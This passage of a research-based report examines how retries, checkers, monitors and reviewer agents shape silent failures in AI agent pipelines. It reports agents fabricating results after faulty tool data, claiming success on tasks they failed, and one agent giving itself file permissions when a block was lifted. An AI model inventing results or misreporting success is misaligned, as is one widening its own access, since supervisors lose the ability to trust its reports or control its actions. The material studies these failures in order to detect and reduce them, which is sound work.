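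### What retries do to the mix of failures

A retry loop changes how a pipeline fails as well as how often. Suppose, again for illustration, that a single attempt has three possible outcomes: a correct result that the checker accepts (probability 0.60), a wrong result that the checker accepts (0.05), and an error that the checker catches (0.35). A pipeline without retries would report a failure whenever the checker caught an error, so 35 percent of tasks would end in a reported failure and 5 percent in a silent one.

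Now allow up to three attempts, and assume that they are independent. The pipeline needs a second attempt in 35 percent of tasks and a third in 0.35², or about 12 percent. On average it therefore makes 1 + 0.35 + 0.1225 = 1.4725 attempts per task, and every attempt has the same chances. This gives

- correct results: 0.60 × 1.4725 ≈ 88 percent
- silent failures: 0.05 × 1.4725 ≈ 7.4 percent
- reported failures: 0.35³ ≈ 4 percent

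One in eight failures used to be silent, and now nearly two in three are. This is mostly because reported failures have become much rarer, but silent failures have also become 50% more common, because each retry gives a wrong result another chance to pass the checker.

Retries don't change the share of delivered results that are wrong, which is one in thirteen (0.05/0.65) with or without them. Even with unlimited attempts, one task in thirteen would end in a silent failure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect checker sets this kind of ceiling however much computing power one uses.

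Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. *CUA-SWE* (2026), for instance, tested agents on repairing software that they could also operate on screen. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 67.6 percent of web tasks per attempt but only 75 percent within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 97 percent within three.

Splitting the example's tasks into equal easy and hard halves, with the same overall averages as before, shows the effect of dependence. On easy tasks, an attempt is right with probability 0.90, wrong but accepted with probability 0.01, and caught with probability 0.09. On hard tasks, these probabilities are 0.30, 0.09 and 0.61.

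| | Correct | Reported failure | Silent failure | Silent share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 35% | 5% | 13% |
| Up to three, independent | 88% | 4% | 7.4% | 63% |
| Up to three, easy and hard tasks | 79% | 11% | 9.5% | 45% |
| Up to three, failures impair later attempts | 77% | 13% | 10.6% | 46% |

With mixed tasks, retries correct fewer results and let more silent failures through. More reported failures also remain, so silent ones make up a smaller share of the total than under independence. Delivered results are worse too. Easy tasks mostly leave the loop after the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, where the checker more often accepts a wrong result. Of the results that pass at the first attempt, 7.7 percent are wrong, compared with 22 percent of those that pass at the third.

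Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming tasks. They let models resubmit code until it passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set to see which accepted programs were correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, they put 58 percent of the tasks in an easy group, where an attempt was correct 87 percent of the time, and the rest in a hard group, where it was correct 13 percent of the time. The basic tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, a single rejection raises the probability that a task is hard from 42 to 83 percent. The probability that an accepted program is wrong rises from 16 percent if it passed on the first attempt to 58 percent if it passed on the third.

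Task difficulty usually varies more smoothly than a split into two groups. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for tasks whose success chances follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The chance that n attempts all fail is B(α, β + n)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the average success rate is 60 percent, but most tasks are solvable either nearly always or hardly ever. For three attempts, the formula reduces to 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 22 percent, whereas independent attempts with the same average success rate would all fail only 6 percent of the time. The factors rise because each failure is further evidence that the task is hard. Repeating a task does not change its underlying chance of success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. When there are many attempts,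 the chance that they all fail depends mostly on how many tasks have a success chance close to zero, according to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

Sometimes, however, a failure may really make the next attempt worse. An agent that keeps its failed attempt in the conversation may build on the same mistake. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with a success chance p₀ for the first attempt and a lower chance p₁ for every later one, so that the chance of success within K attempts is

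p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

The last row of the table adds an imperfect checker to this idea. After a failure, each new attempt has a 0.30 probability of being right, 0.10 of being wrong but accepted, and 0.60 of being wrong and caught. The totals are close to those for mixed tasks, but the remedies differ. If failed attempts contaminate later ones, the pipeline should clear the conversation before trying again. If the tasks are hard, it should pass them to a person. Yang fits the model to a coding agent that gained far less from retries than independence predicts, but agents that started every attempt afresh showed even larger gaps. A smaller gain than predicted therefore does not prove contamination. Testing for it would require running the same tasks with and without the old attempts in the conversation.

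### The errors that get through

Checkers also change which errors a supervisor meets. Take a pipeline that makes errors in 10 percent of its tasks. Nine in ten of these errors are easy to detect, such as a missing region, and the checker catches 99 percent of them. The other tenth are hard to detect, such as a wrong rule for refunds, and the checker catches only 20 percent. In 10,000 tasks this gives:

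| | Errors made | Caught | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Hard to detect | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 911 | 89 |

The delivered error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.9 percent, but about 90 percent of the delivered errors are hard ones. A manager who learned to be careful by finding missing regions now receives reports that are almost always complete, with occasional errors that take knowledge of the business to notice.

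A log of corrections has the opposite bias, since 891 of its 911 entries are easy errors. A manager who read it as a sample of what goes wrong would look for missing regions, but only nine of those errors got through. Detecting every easy error would only lower delivered errors from 89 to 80, whereas catching 60 percent of the hard ones would lower them to 49.

Someone who knows the catch rate for each kind of error can correct for the two biases. If the catch rate is d, the expected number of errors that got through for each one in the log is (1 − d)/d, which is about 0.01 for an easy error and 4 for a hard one. The 20 hard errors in the log are easy to overlook among 911 entries, but they imply an expected 80 more in delivered reports. The manager could estimate how many errors remain in the finished reports from a log sorted by kind of error and catch rates measured with planted errors,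 but not from the total count alone.

### The case for judging by results

People who regard recovered errors as noise can accept this arithmetic and still prefer to judge by outcomes. In the example with independent retries, total failures fall from 40 percent to about 12 percent, so 284 more tasks in every thousand end correctly. The supervisor sees 13 fewer reported failures for each additional silent one. Retries are therefore worthwhile unless a silent failure does more than 13 times as much harm as a reported one, and a wrong figure in a weekly overview probably doesn't. With mixed tasks the break-even point drops to about 5, so retrying is still right for plenty of work, though perhaps not for commissions, where a wrong figure can go straight into someone's pay.

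Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong program that passed the basic tests as a loss of 4. For all four models compared, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. When the penalty for wrong programs was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. This supports a low retry limit for risky work, which a team can set from measured outcomes without asking supervisors to read about corrections.

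Silent failures do not necessarily rise when a pipeline corrects itself. They rose in the retry example because the checker was equally lax at every attempt. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports on agents that draw objects with computer-aided design software. When the agents had a single attempt and could not check their work, they wrongly claimed success in 22 of 156 runs. When they could work in steps and had to measure the object before claiming to be done, the number fell to 5. With the same feedback but the older, looser rule for claiming completion, it was 14. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the stricter rule, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

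Some silent failures would also remain if retries were turned off. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment an agent first accepts faulty data, before any retry.

Many recovered errors are irrelevant to someone judging an answer. The timeout in the sales run doesn't show whether the model handles refunds correctly. If timeouts are equally common in runs that produce correct reports and runs that produce wrong ones, learning about a timeout doesn't change the probability that the report is wrong. Reading about forty of them also leaves a manager less time to recompute a total.

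### Which recovered errors are informative

Knowing about a recovered error is useful to a supervisor if runs that contain it are more likely to contain an undetected error, or if its cause will produce more errors that the checker may miss. The mishaps in the sales run vary widely in how useful they are by this standard.

A record of a timeout has little value if the pipeline was only reading data. When a timeout interrupts an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, it may be unclear whether the action took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested such ambiguous failures and found that agents which simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the actual state before retrying reduced this repetition, though a check can still be wrong if it reads outdated data. A supervisor therefore has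 good reason to want a record of any retried action that is not safe to repeat, even if the final message reports success.

Text in a number field also matters little in a single run, because the harness catches every instance. This makes (1 − d)/d zero, so the entry implies no missed errors of the same kind. A sudden rise in such errors could still mean that the provider has changed the model, which would be a reason to measure the other catch rates again.

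The refund mistake deserves the manager's attention because its cause persists and the reviewer may miss it. If the reviewer catches four refund mistakes in five, the manager can expect one in a delivered report for every four in the log. If it catches one in five, the manager can expect four in delivered reports for every one in the log. The manager can rewrite the refund instructions without knowing the exact catch rate, because doing so takes little work.

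When tasks vary in difficulty, a report that passed on the third attempt is almost three times as likely to be wrong as one that passed on the first. If attempts were independent, the number of rejections would not help predict whether the final report was wrong. A manager with time to check one report in ten should start with those that were rejected repeatedly. A count of attempts is too crude for choosing these reports if it includes timeouts. When the checker rejects a draft for its content, the record should also keep that draft, because the checker may have rejected a correct figure.

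## Experiments that break an agent's tools: what retries recover and what they hide

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose and recording how the rest responds. Engineers have long tested computers this way, and some do it to live online services. To test an agent, experimenters usually put a layer of software between the model and its tools. The layer passes most calls through unchanged but makes a chosen one fail, for example by returning an error message or dropping half the rows of a database result. Because the experimenters know what broke and what the right answer was, they can count the silent failures that an ordinary deployment never records.

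### Thirty tasks and nine kinds of fault

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports an experiment on RetryRealistic, a testbed where agents work with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer, one tool call that the experimenters break, and another route to the answer. Three of the nine fault types (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) are temporary, and retrying the call works half the time. The other six are permanent and include refused permission, garbled output and "partial success", in which the call seems to work but returns only some of the data.

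Four agents ran every task three times under each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer. An answer counted as fabricated, and so as a silent failure, if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. It counted as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
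|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Haiku recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. It also reported fewer failures, so a supervisor who compared the two by their failure notices would wrongly rank Haiku higher.

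Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data, in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 15.3 percent when permission was refused and 6.1 percent when the database was locked. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2 percent of its runs with partial data. The partial-data rates are probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, the tool's reply contained nothing the fault could degrade.

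The paper concludes that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. Its averages support this, but fault type accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in fabrication, and the model for about 4 percent. Most of the variation comes from other sources, such as differences between tasks.

### Retries and invented answers

The runs with persistent faults show the opposite of the pattern we would expect if failed retries led to fabrication by filling the agent's conversation with misleading fragments.

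| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| Two | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| Three or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Agents that retried three or more times seldom got the right answer, because these faults never clear, but they nearly always reported the failure. This counts against the simple claim that pipelines hide more when they retry more.

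Retrying probably did not cause the honesty, however. More likely, a visible error makes an agent both more persistent and more honest. The table counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. Partial data arrives without an error message, so runs with partial data, which are the most prone to fabrication, end up in the top row. When the tool denied permission or required a login, agents fabricated in 11 to 15 percent of runs, however often they retried.

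The model also chose to make these retries itself, after seeing the error message. A harness that retries silently hides that message from the model. If the harness then falls back on old data, as in the earlier example of a database copy from Saturday night, it turns a fault that came with an error message into one that doesn't. The experiment did not test such a harness, but its results suggest that faults without error messages are the more dangerous kind to give a model.

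The paper calls the main cause of fabrication "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, neither retries nor flags it, and builds an answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where partial or garbled data reached the agent, it repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those runs ended in fabrication. To check that the data itself was responsible, the experimenters broke the same call at the same point and varied only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8 percent after an empty one and 16.0 percent after a refusal. DeepSeek fabricated in 25 percent of runs after partial data and in none after a refusal, while the small Llama model's rates differed little, at 37 and 33 percent.

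### Failures with and without an error message

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds after a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single value from an internal system, such as a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool to get the value, but the tool never returned anything usable. In two of the eight failure types, the tool's reply was marked as an error. In the other six, it was marked "ok", but the value was missing, garbled, outdated or blacked out. The researchers counted the model's response as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's reply couldn't support, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as that the model wasn't allowed to look up balances.

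The dishonest share was 10 percent with a neutral prompt, 14 percent with a prompt that included an instruction to base the answer on the tool's output, and 25 percent with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework. None of the nine framework prompts that Sethi and colleagues audited included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

With the second of these prompts, the model gave no dishonest response in any of the 172 cases where the reply was marked as an error. When the reply was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3 percent of responses were dishonest. Some of these repeated the placeholder as if it were the balance, which a reader would spot at once, so the share that would deceive someone is lower.

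The two experiments found different effects from missing data. Cut-off replies were the worst fault in RetryRealistic, but they led to dishonesty in only 3.5 percent of cases in the study by Sethi and colleagues. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, while RetryRealistic left rows that still added up to a plausible total. The second kind of cut should worry the sales manager more, because a query that returns two thirds of the week's orders still produces four plausible regional figures.

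In longer tasks, where agents have other material from which to build an answer, they may not report an error honestly even when they receive an error message. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. In 12 runs with two Qwen3 models, the agent reported the problem in seven and wrote a results file with invented data in five. When the software that runs the model restated the error in a new message and added an instruction to tell the user what had happened, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs.

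*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice a fault. Across six models and 1,920 runs, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of cases and a plausible wrong value in 58.8 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of cases where the tool call had worked, so the real gap between noticing explicit errors and noticing wrong values may be wider than the first two figures suggest. Telling agents in the prompt to check every result made no difference. *AgentCheck* (2026), which tested five agent configurations, also found that faulty data without an error message was a bigger weakness than crashes.

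An agent that gives a wrong answer may not have ignored evidence, because the evidence may appear only afterwards. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faults such as a booking tool that confirms a flight change without making it. One agent told the customer that the flight had changed, then looked up the reservation, which had not changed. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared in the conversation. The evidence came before the first use of the information in 17 runs and after it in 27. When the evidence comes later, the trace may contain proof that the customer was misinformed, but a supervisor would have to read past the agent's confident message to find it.

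### Checks before delivery

RetryRealistic's designers also built a Monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Once an error appears in the trace, the Monitor reviews each later step and can add instructions to the agent's next turn. Before the agent delivers its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures occur in any tool output and recalculates sums, averages and counts. Only answers that pass go to a model, which checks whether they answer the question asked. If an answer fails either check, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

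The designers chose to check answers with code after an early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Honest failures fell only from 37.1 to 33.0 percent. Among runs that delivered an answer, the share that was wrong dropped from about 27 to 16 percent. Users can't see the Monitor any more than they can see a retry loop, but it made silent failures rarer because it checks more strictly than the agent does. However, it also reduced Haiku's correct answers by 5.7 points while reducing its fabrications by 6.9 points.

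The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted, because no error appeared to trigger it. Recalculating does not help either, because a total calculated from half the rows will still match those rows.

A supervisor with the full trace would have the same difficulty. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gives the example of an archive search whose output begins "Found 20 document(s)" and then lists them. If the output does not indicate how complete the list is, neither the agent nor anyone who checks its answer against that output can find out. A log of corrections would not help, because the pipeline never had the evidence. The tool has to supply it, for example by reporting how many records it left out.

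Sethi and colleagues tested a much simpler safeguard. They added what they count as one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write either OK or FAILED on its own line before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Of 688 questions, 92 changed from a dishonest response to an honest one, and one changed from honest to dishonest. With an instruction to verify the data but no set way to declare failure, the rate was 6.5 percent. Under CrewAI's prompt, the OK-or-FAILED instruction cut the rate from 28 to 6 percent on the half of the subject areas held back for testing.

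The line is useful to a supervisor as well, because a simple program can search for it. More than 99 percent of responses marked FAILED were honest, and when the model left the line out, nearly half the responses were fabricated. But the tests don't show how often the instruction would make a model report failure when its data was fine, because every question in this benchmark had an unusable tool reply. That rate matters because a supervisor who got a false FAILED every week would soon stop reading the line.

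The instruction also depends on the model noticing the problem. In RetryRealistic, a similar appeal to honesty lowered fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall but left it at about 40 percent for partial data.

Reasoning seems to help agents notice faults, though the evidence conflicts. When the same experimenters stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent while the share of correct answers stayed the same. But Kraishan compared models trained for long reasoning with ordinary versions from the same families and found that the reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often. The comparisons differ in two ways. Kraishan's models differed in training as well as in how much they reasoned, and Kraishan judged noticing from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted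 as having missed it. A supervisor who sees only what the agent writes can't distinguish those two cases either.

### Recoveries with side effects

The failed calls described so far were mostly reads. Repeating a write can do damage that the final result may not show. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested this in a simulator with two office tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. Some calls timed out after the action had already taken effect. An agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite either retried immediately or used a wrapper, software around each tool that checked the records before allowing a retry.

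| At the highest fault level | Retry at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer task: success | 64% | 100% |
| Customer task: runs with duplicated actions | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice task: success | 96% | 100% |
| Invoice task: runs with duplicated actions | 76% | 20% |

On the invoice task, the agent that retried immediately succeeded 96 percent of the time but duplicated an action in about three quarters of its runs. Someone who graded only the final state would have found almost nothing wrong. The benefit of checking before retrying is probably smaller in practice, because the experimenters had instructed this agent to retry without checking. Each cell of the table is also based on only 25 runs.

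A separate test on the customer task included a third arrangement, which checks whether the action took effect and reports a failure if it can't confirm success, but never retries. It succeeded in about 80 percent of runs and duplicated actions in 20 percent, while checking and then retrying succeeded in 72 percent and duplicated actions in 28 percent. The differences are small enough to be chance, but in this test an agent that passed its doubtful cases to a person did no worse than one that tried to resolve them itself.

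Like Synaptic's retry component, the wrapper withholds ambiguous replies from the model, so the model cannot report them even if it is instructed to list problems.

Some recoveries do more than repeat an action. RetryRealistic normally stops agents from changing file permissions. When the experimenters lifted this block, DeepSeek's success rate on tasks where it was refused access to a file rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, because it gave itself access. The benchmark counts these as correct recoveries. On a company's server, whoever restricted the file might have had a reason, and would want to know about the change even if the answer was good.

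Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied errors that agents had made without injected faults. They restored the state just after each error and had different models continue from there. In one of their three environments, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own tests, but 40 of those still contained the original error, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. A good outcome there meant the error was gone only about half the time, contrary to what people assume when they treat recovered errors as noise.

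### What a failed attempt does to the next one

Yang's model of context contamination, introduced in the previous section, describes how a failed attempt left in the conversation harms the next one. Yang's evidence comes from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three attempts in the same conversation. The two extra attempts solved only about a fifth of the tasks that had failed at first.

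Yang's formula matches these results if each later attempt succeeds 11.3 percent of the time. Yang reports an error of less than 0.001, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the formula has one adjustable number here and Yang fitted it to one observation. Applying the same formula to two other coding agents, which Yang mentions as a separate case, shows that the fit proves little.

| Agent | Later attempts | First attempt | All attempts | Expected if independent | Implied success of each later attempt |
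|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent (3 attempts) | Same conversation | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 11% |
| USEagent (5 attempts) | Fresh start | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% | 7% |
| OpenHands (5 attempts) | Fresh start | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% | 7% |

Later attempts succeeded even less often for the two agents that started afresh, so hard tasks may account for all of Verdent's drop.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it measured the same models on the same tasks before and after a failure. When the models had four actions to choose from, the probability of making the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure was on record. These models were very small, though, and larger ones may not repeat their own mistakes as readily.

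Yang recommends clearing the conversation before a retry, but this removes the failure from the first place a supervisor would later look. It may not help the model either. Woo and colleagues report that the small models repeated the failed call most often when the harness had deleted all record of it, presumably because they had no sign that it had failed. Replacing the bare record with a short description of the failure removed 76 percent of the increase. In their own experiments, deleting the failed exchange caused some Llama models to keep calling a tool when they should have stopped and told the user. Keeping the exchange and adding a note avoided this, although one Qwen model did slightly worse that way.

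So a model and its supervisor may both be better off if the failure stays on record, but the record can still be misleading. In the system that Woo and colleagues built, the added note appears only in the text sent to the model, not in the agent's own history. Someone who read that history without also checking the server's log would see an agent change course for no apparent reason.

### What each design leaves for a supervisor

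In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) explicitly aims to make failures visible. The proposed harness keeps a map of tools with a weight on every connection and follows the path to the goal with the lowest total weight. If a payment provider fails, the harness gives its connections infinite weight and computes a new path, perhaps through a second provider, without calling the model. If no path remains, it calls the model to reduce the goal. Bholani argues that a failure is then "never a silent skip", because the harness either logs a reroute or explicitly escalates.

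The argument is against fixed workflows, in which programmers write a fallback for each failure they foresee. Eight tools can have 256 combinations of working and broken, and programmers are unlikely to cover them all. In one scenario, a customer's refund went through and then both email and text messaging failed. The workflow had a fallback from email to text but none for losing both, so it finished normally and the customer heard nothing about the refund.

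Bholani ran 19 scenarios. The fixed workflow failed silently in three of them, each time with several tools down at once. Neither the router nor an agent that consulted a model at every step had any silent failures, but the agent needed 123 model calls and the router needed nine.

These results show little more than that the routing logic works as designed, because the tools were mock-ups, the model's replies were scripted, and the tool failures were outright outages. A scripted model cannot invent an answer, which may be why the agent that consulted it looked so dependable. RetryRealistic's agents work similarly, with a model choosing each step, and they fabricated in 17.3 percent of runs. The router would also treat a tool that returned half its rows as healthy, because its monitors look for outages, and Bholani lists incorrect data among the failures still to be tested. Bholani's estimate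 that a fixed workflow handling 10,000 tasks a day would have 10 to 25 silent failures is based on assumed failure rates.

The designs in this section differ widely in where they leave a trace of the error.

| Design | What happens to the error | Where a supervisor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Model retries by itself | Error message stays in the conversation | Trace |
| Harness clears the conversation, then retries | Failed attempt disappears from the conversation | Harness log, if there is one |
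| Wrapper checks before retrying | Wrapper settles doubtful cases without the model | Wrapper log, if there is one |
| RetryRealistic's Monitor | Monitor sends the agent corrections | Trace |
| OK or FAILED line | Model declares the failure | The delivered answer |
| Bholani's router | Harness reroutes or escalates | Log of reroutes, read by an operations team |

A person who reads only the result sees just the OK or FAILED line, which covers failures that remain but not errors the pipeline has repaired. None of these experiments included a human supervisor, so they can show where the evidence is but not whether anyone would use it.

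### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, one of 12 models that Dokme and colleagues tested. Even this model fixed an existing error and met all the other requirements in only 16 percent of cases without help and 27 percent with a repair plan. Some of the errors could not be fixed.

GPT-6.1-sol differed most from the other models in what it told the user. In simulated telecom and banking customer service, it told the user about the error in 74 percent of runs without a repair plan, although in some of these the experimenters had told it that an error existed or where it was. No other model told the user in more than 6 percent. GPT-6.1-sol reported far more errors than it fixed, correcting only 24 percent with no help and 37 percent when it knew the location. In nine of its 11 complete recoveries with the location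 given, it repaired the error before reporting it.

One model from one company is too little evidence of a trend. Other models had also made most of the errors, and an agent may admit those more readily than its own. Dokme and colleagues used a model to judge whether an agent had acknowledged the error, and no people checked its judgements. Their results do show that reporting an error and repairing it are separate abilities. With a repair plan, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61 percent of its customer-service runs but corrected none of the errors.

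## Experiments on reviewer agents: which errors they pass

A reviewer agent can read what the first agent wrote, run tests on the work, or look up the stored state, which is what the databases, files and accounts contain once the first agent has finished. In the sales run, a reviewer that only read the draft could spot a missing region, and a test could confirm that the four figures add up to the total. Neither would reveal the refund mistake, because $131,000 is a plausible figure for North and a total that includes it still adds up. The reviewer caught the mistake because it recomputed the figure from the rows.

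Recomputing from the same rows cannot reveal orders that the first model's query missed. A second model helps most when it has evidence the first one lacked or ignored.

### Claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the stored state shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. The study uses recorded runs from two public benchmarks. Tau2-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and AppWorld gives coding agents chores in simulated personal apps, such as payments and music. In both, a program checks the final state against the task's requirements and ignores anything the agent wrote about its own success, so researchers can compare what the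 agent claimed with what it did.

AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result, so Advani left them out. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and in 1,425 of those (75.8 percent) the status was "success". The share ranged from 67 percent for Llama 3 to 89 percent for DeepSeekCoder. These figures exclude failed runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, and the models are now old.

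The tau2-bench runs used newer models, and 36 percent of their 1,730 failures were false successes. Models differed even more, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen is trained to reason at length, but its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Independent evidence may discourage false claims, but only one setting provided it, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

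Advani then had five models judge whether each tau2-bench agent had completed its task. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification did not help. The judges relied largely on wording. On a scale from 0 (not completed) to 1 (completed), three of them rated runs that ended in a confident claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that ended in an admission of failure. The judges therefore did best on failures that the agents had already admitted, which a supervisor could find without a judge.

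A much simpler program, which counts words and word pairs in the agent's messages, did better. It learns from runs with known outcomes which words and pairs go with false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, it scored 0.83. When Advani trained it on airline runs and applied it to retail runs, or the reverse, it scored only about 0.67. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, it recovered most of the loss. A company could build such a classifier cheaply, but only if someone first recorded which of its agents' claims were false.

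Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10 percent of runs, the classifier found 72 percent of false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes must have been much more common in the set of runs it was tested on. The share of false successes in a set equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes found. Half of the classifier's flags were right, so about 7 percent of the runs in its set must have been false successes. The judge was right in 58 percent of its flags, which puts the share in its set at about 45 percent. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of that set would have found little more than a fifth of the false successes. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are the fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

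The AppWorld results are less useful for comparing judges with classifiers because the judges rated only false successes and admitted failures, with no completed tasks. A perfect judge of completion would rate both groups as incomplete and score 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.54 is not evidence of poor judgement. The classifier scored 0.95 at separating the two groups, but the status field already separates them.

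### Flaws behind passing tests

Tests are harder to mislead with confident wording, but they cover only what someone thought to test. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks that required secure code to seven agent frameworks, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini. A security scanner and a program that scored risky patterns then checked the code that passed the available functional tests. They flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable traces, and the researchers confirmed 170 by hand as silent failures, about one in six of the usable traces.

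One task was to repair code that built a system command from user input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. Nearly half of the confirmed failures (82) were omissions of this kind. In another 52 the agent introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it built a defence that an attacker could get around.

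Bai and colleagues also traced where each flaw began. In one task, a planner agent divided a file-reading job into steps but left out the requirement to keep users inside one folder. The engineer agent implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer agent checked that the function worked and approved it. Of the 115 failures in frameworks with several agents, 87 followed one of three similar routes, in which the flaw started with a planner or designer and then got past a reviewer. The later agents judged correctness by the plan, so reviewers didn't check for requirements it had left out.

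These cases can't show how often reviewers miss such flaws, because the 170 exclude any case where a reviewer caught the flaw and the engineer repaired it. The researchers also added no security instructions beyond those in the task, so a reviewer with a specific list of vulnerabilities to look for might have done better.

### Warnings that agents ignore

The reviewers in that study lacked a security requirement. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested what happens when a checker has good evidence of an error. An API, an interface through which one program queries another, fails silently when it ignores part of a request and returns a plausible but wrong result. The researchers found such failures in 11 of 15 public research services. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, giving totals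 up to 691 times too large.

In the main experiment, agents had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, while the server ignored a condition or miscounted in some other way. Nothing in the reply revealed the fault, but a harness can detect many such faults with two more queries, because

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose the sales database has 500 orders from North and ignores any filter on refunds. Queries for North orders with refunds and without refunds each return 500, so the two counts add up to 1,000 instead of 500.

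| Arrangement (average of seven open models) | Wrong answers when the API was faulty |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Reviewer that checks each call before it runs | 73.8% |
| Judge without the extra queries, advising the agent | 71.7% |
| Judge without the extra queries, able to block the result | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries, advising the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge with the extra queries, able to block the result | 6.1% |
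| Warning from the harness | 70.1% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% |

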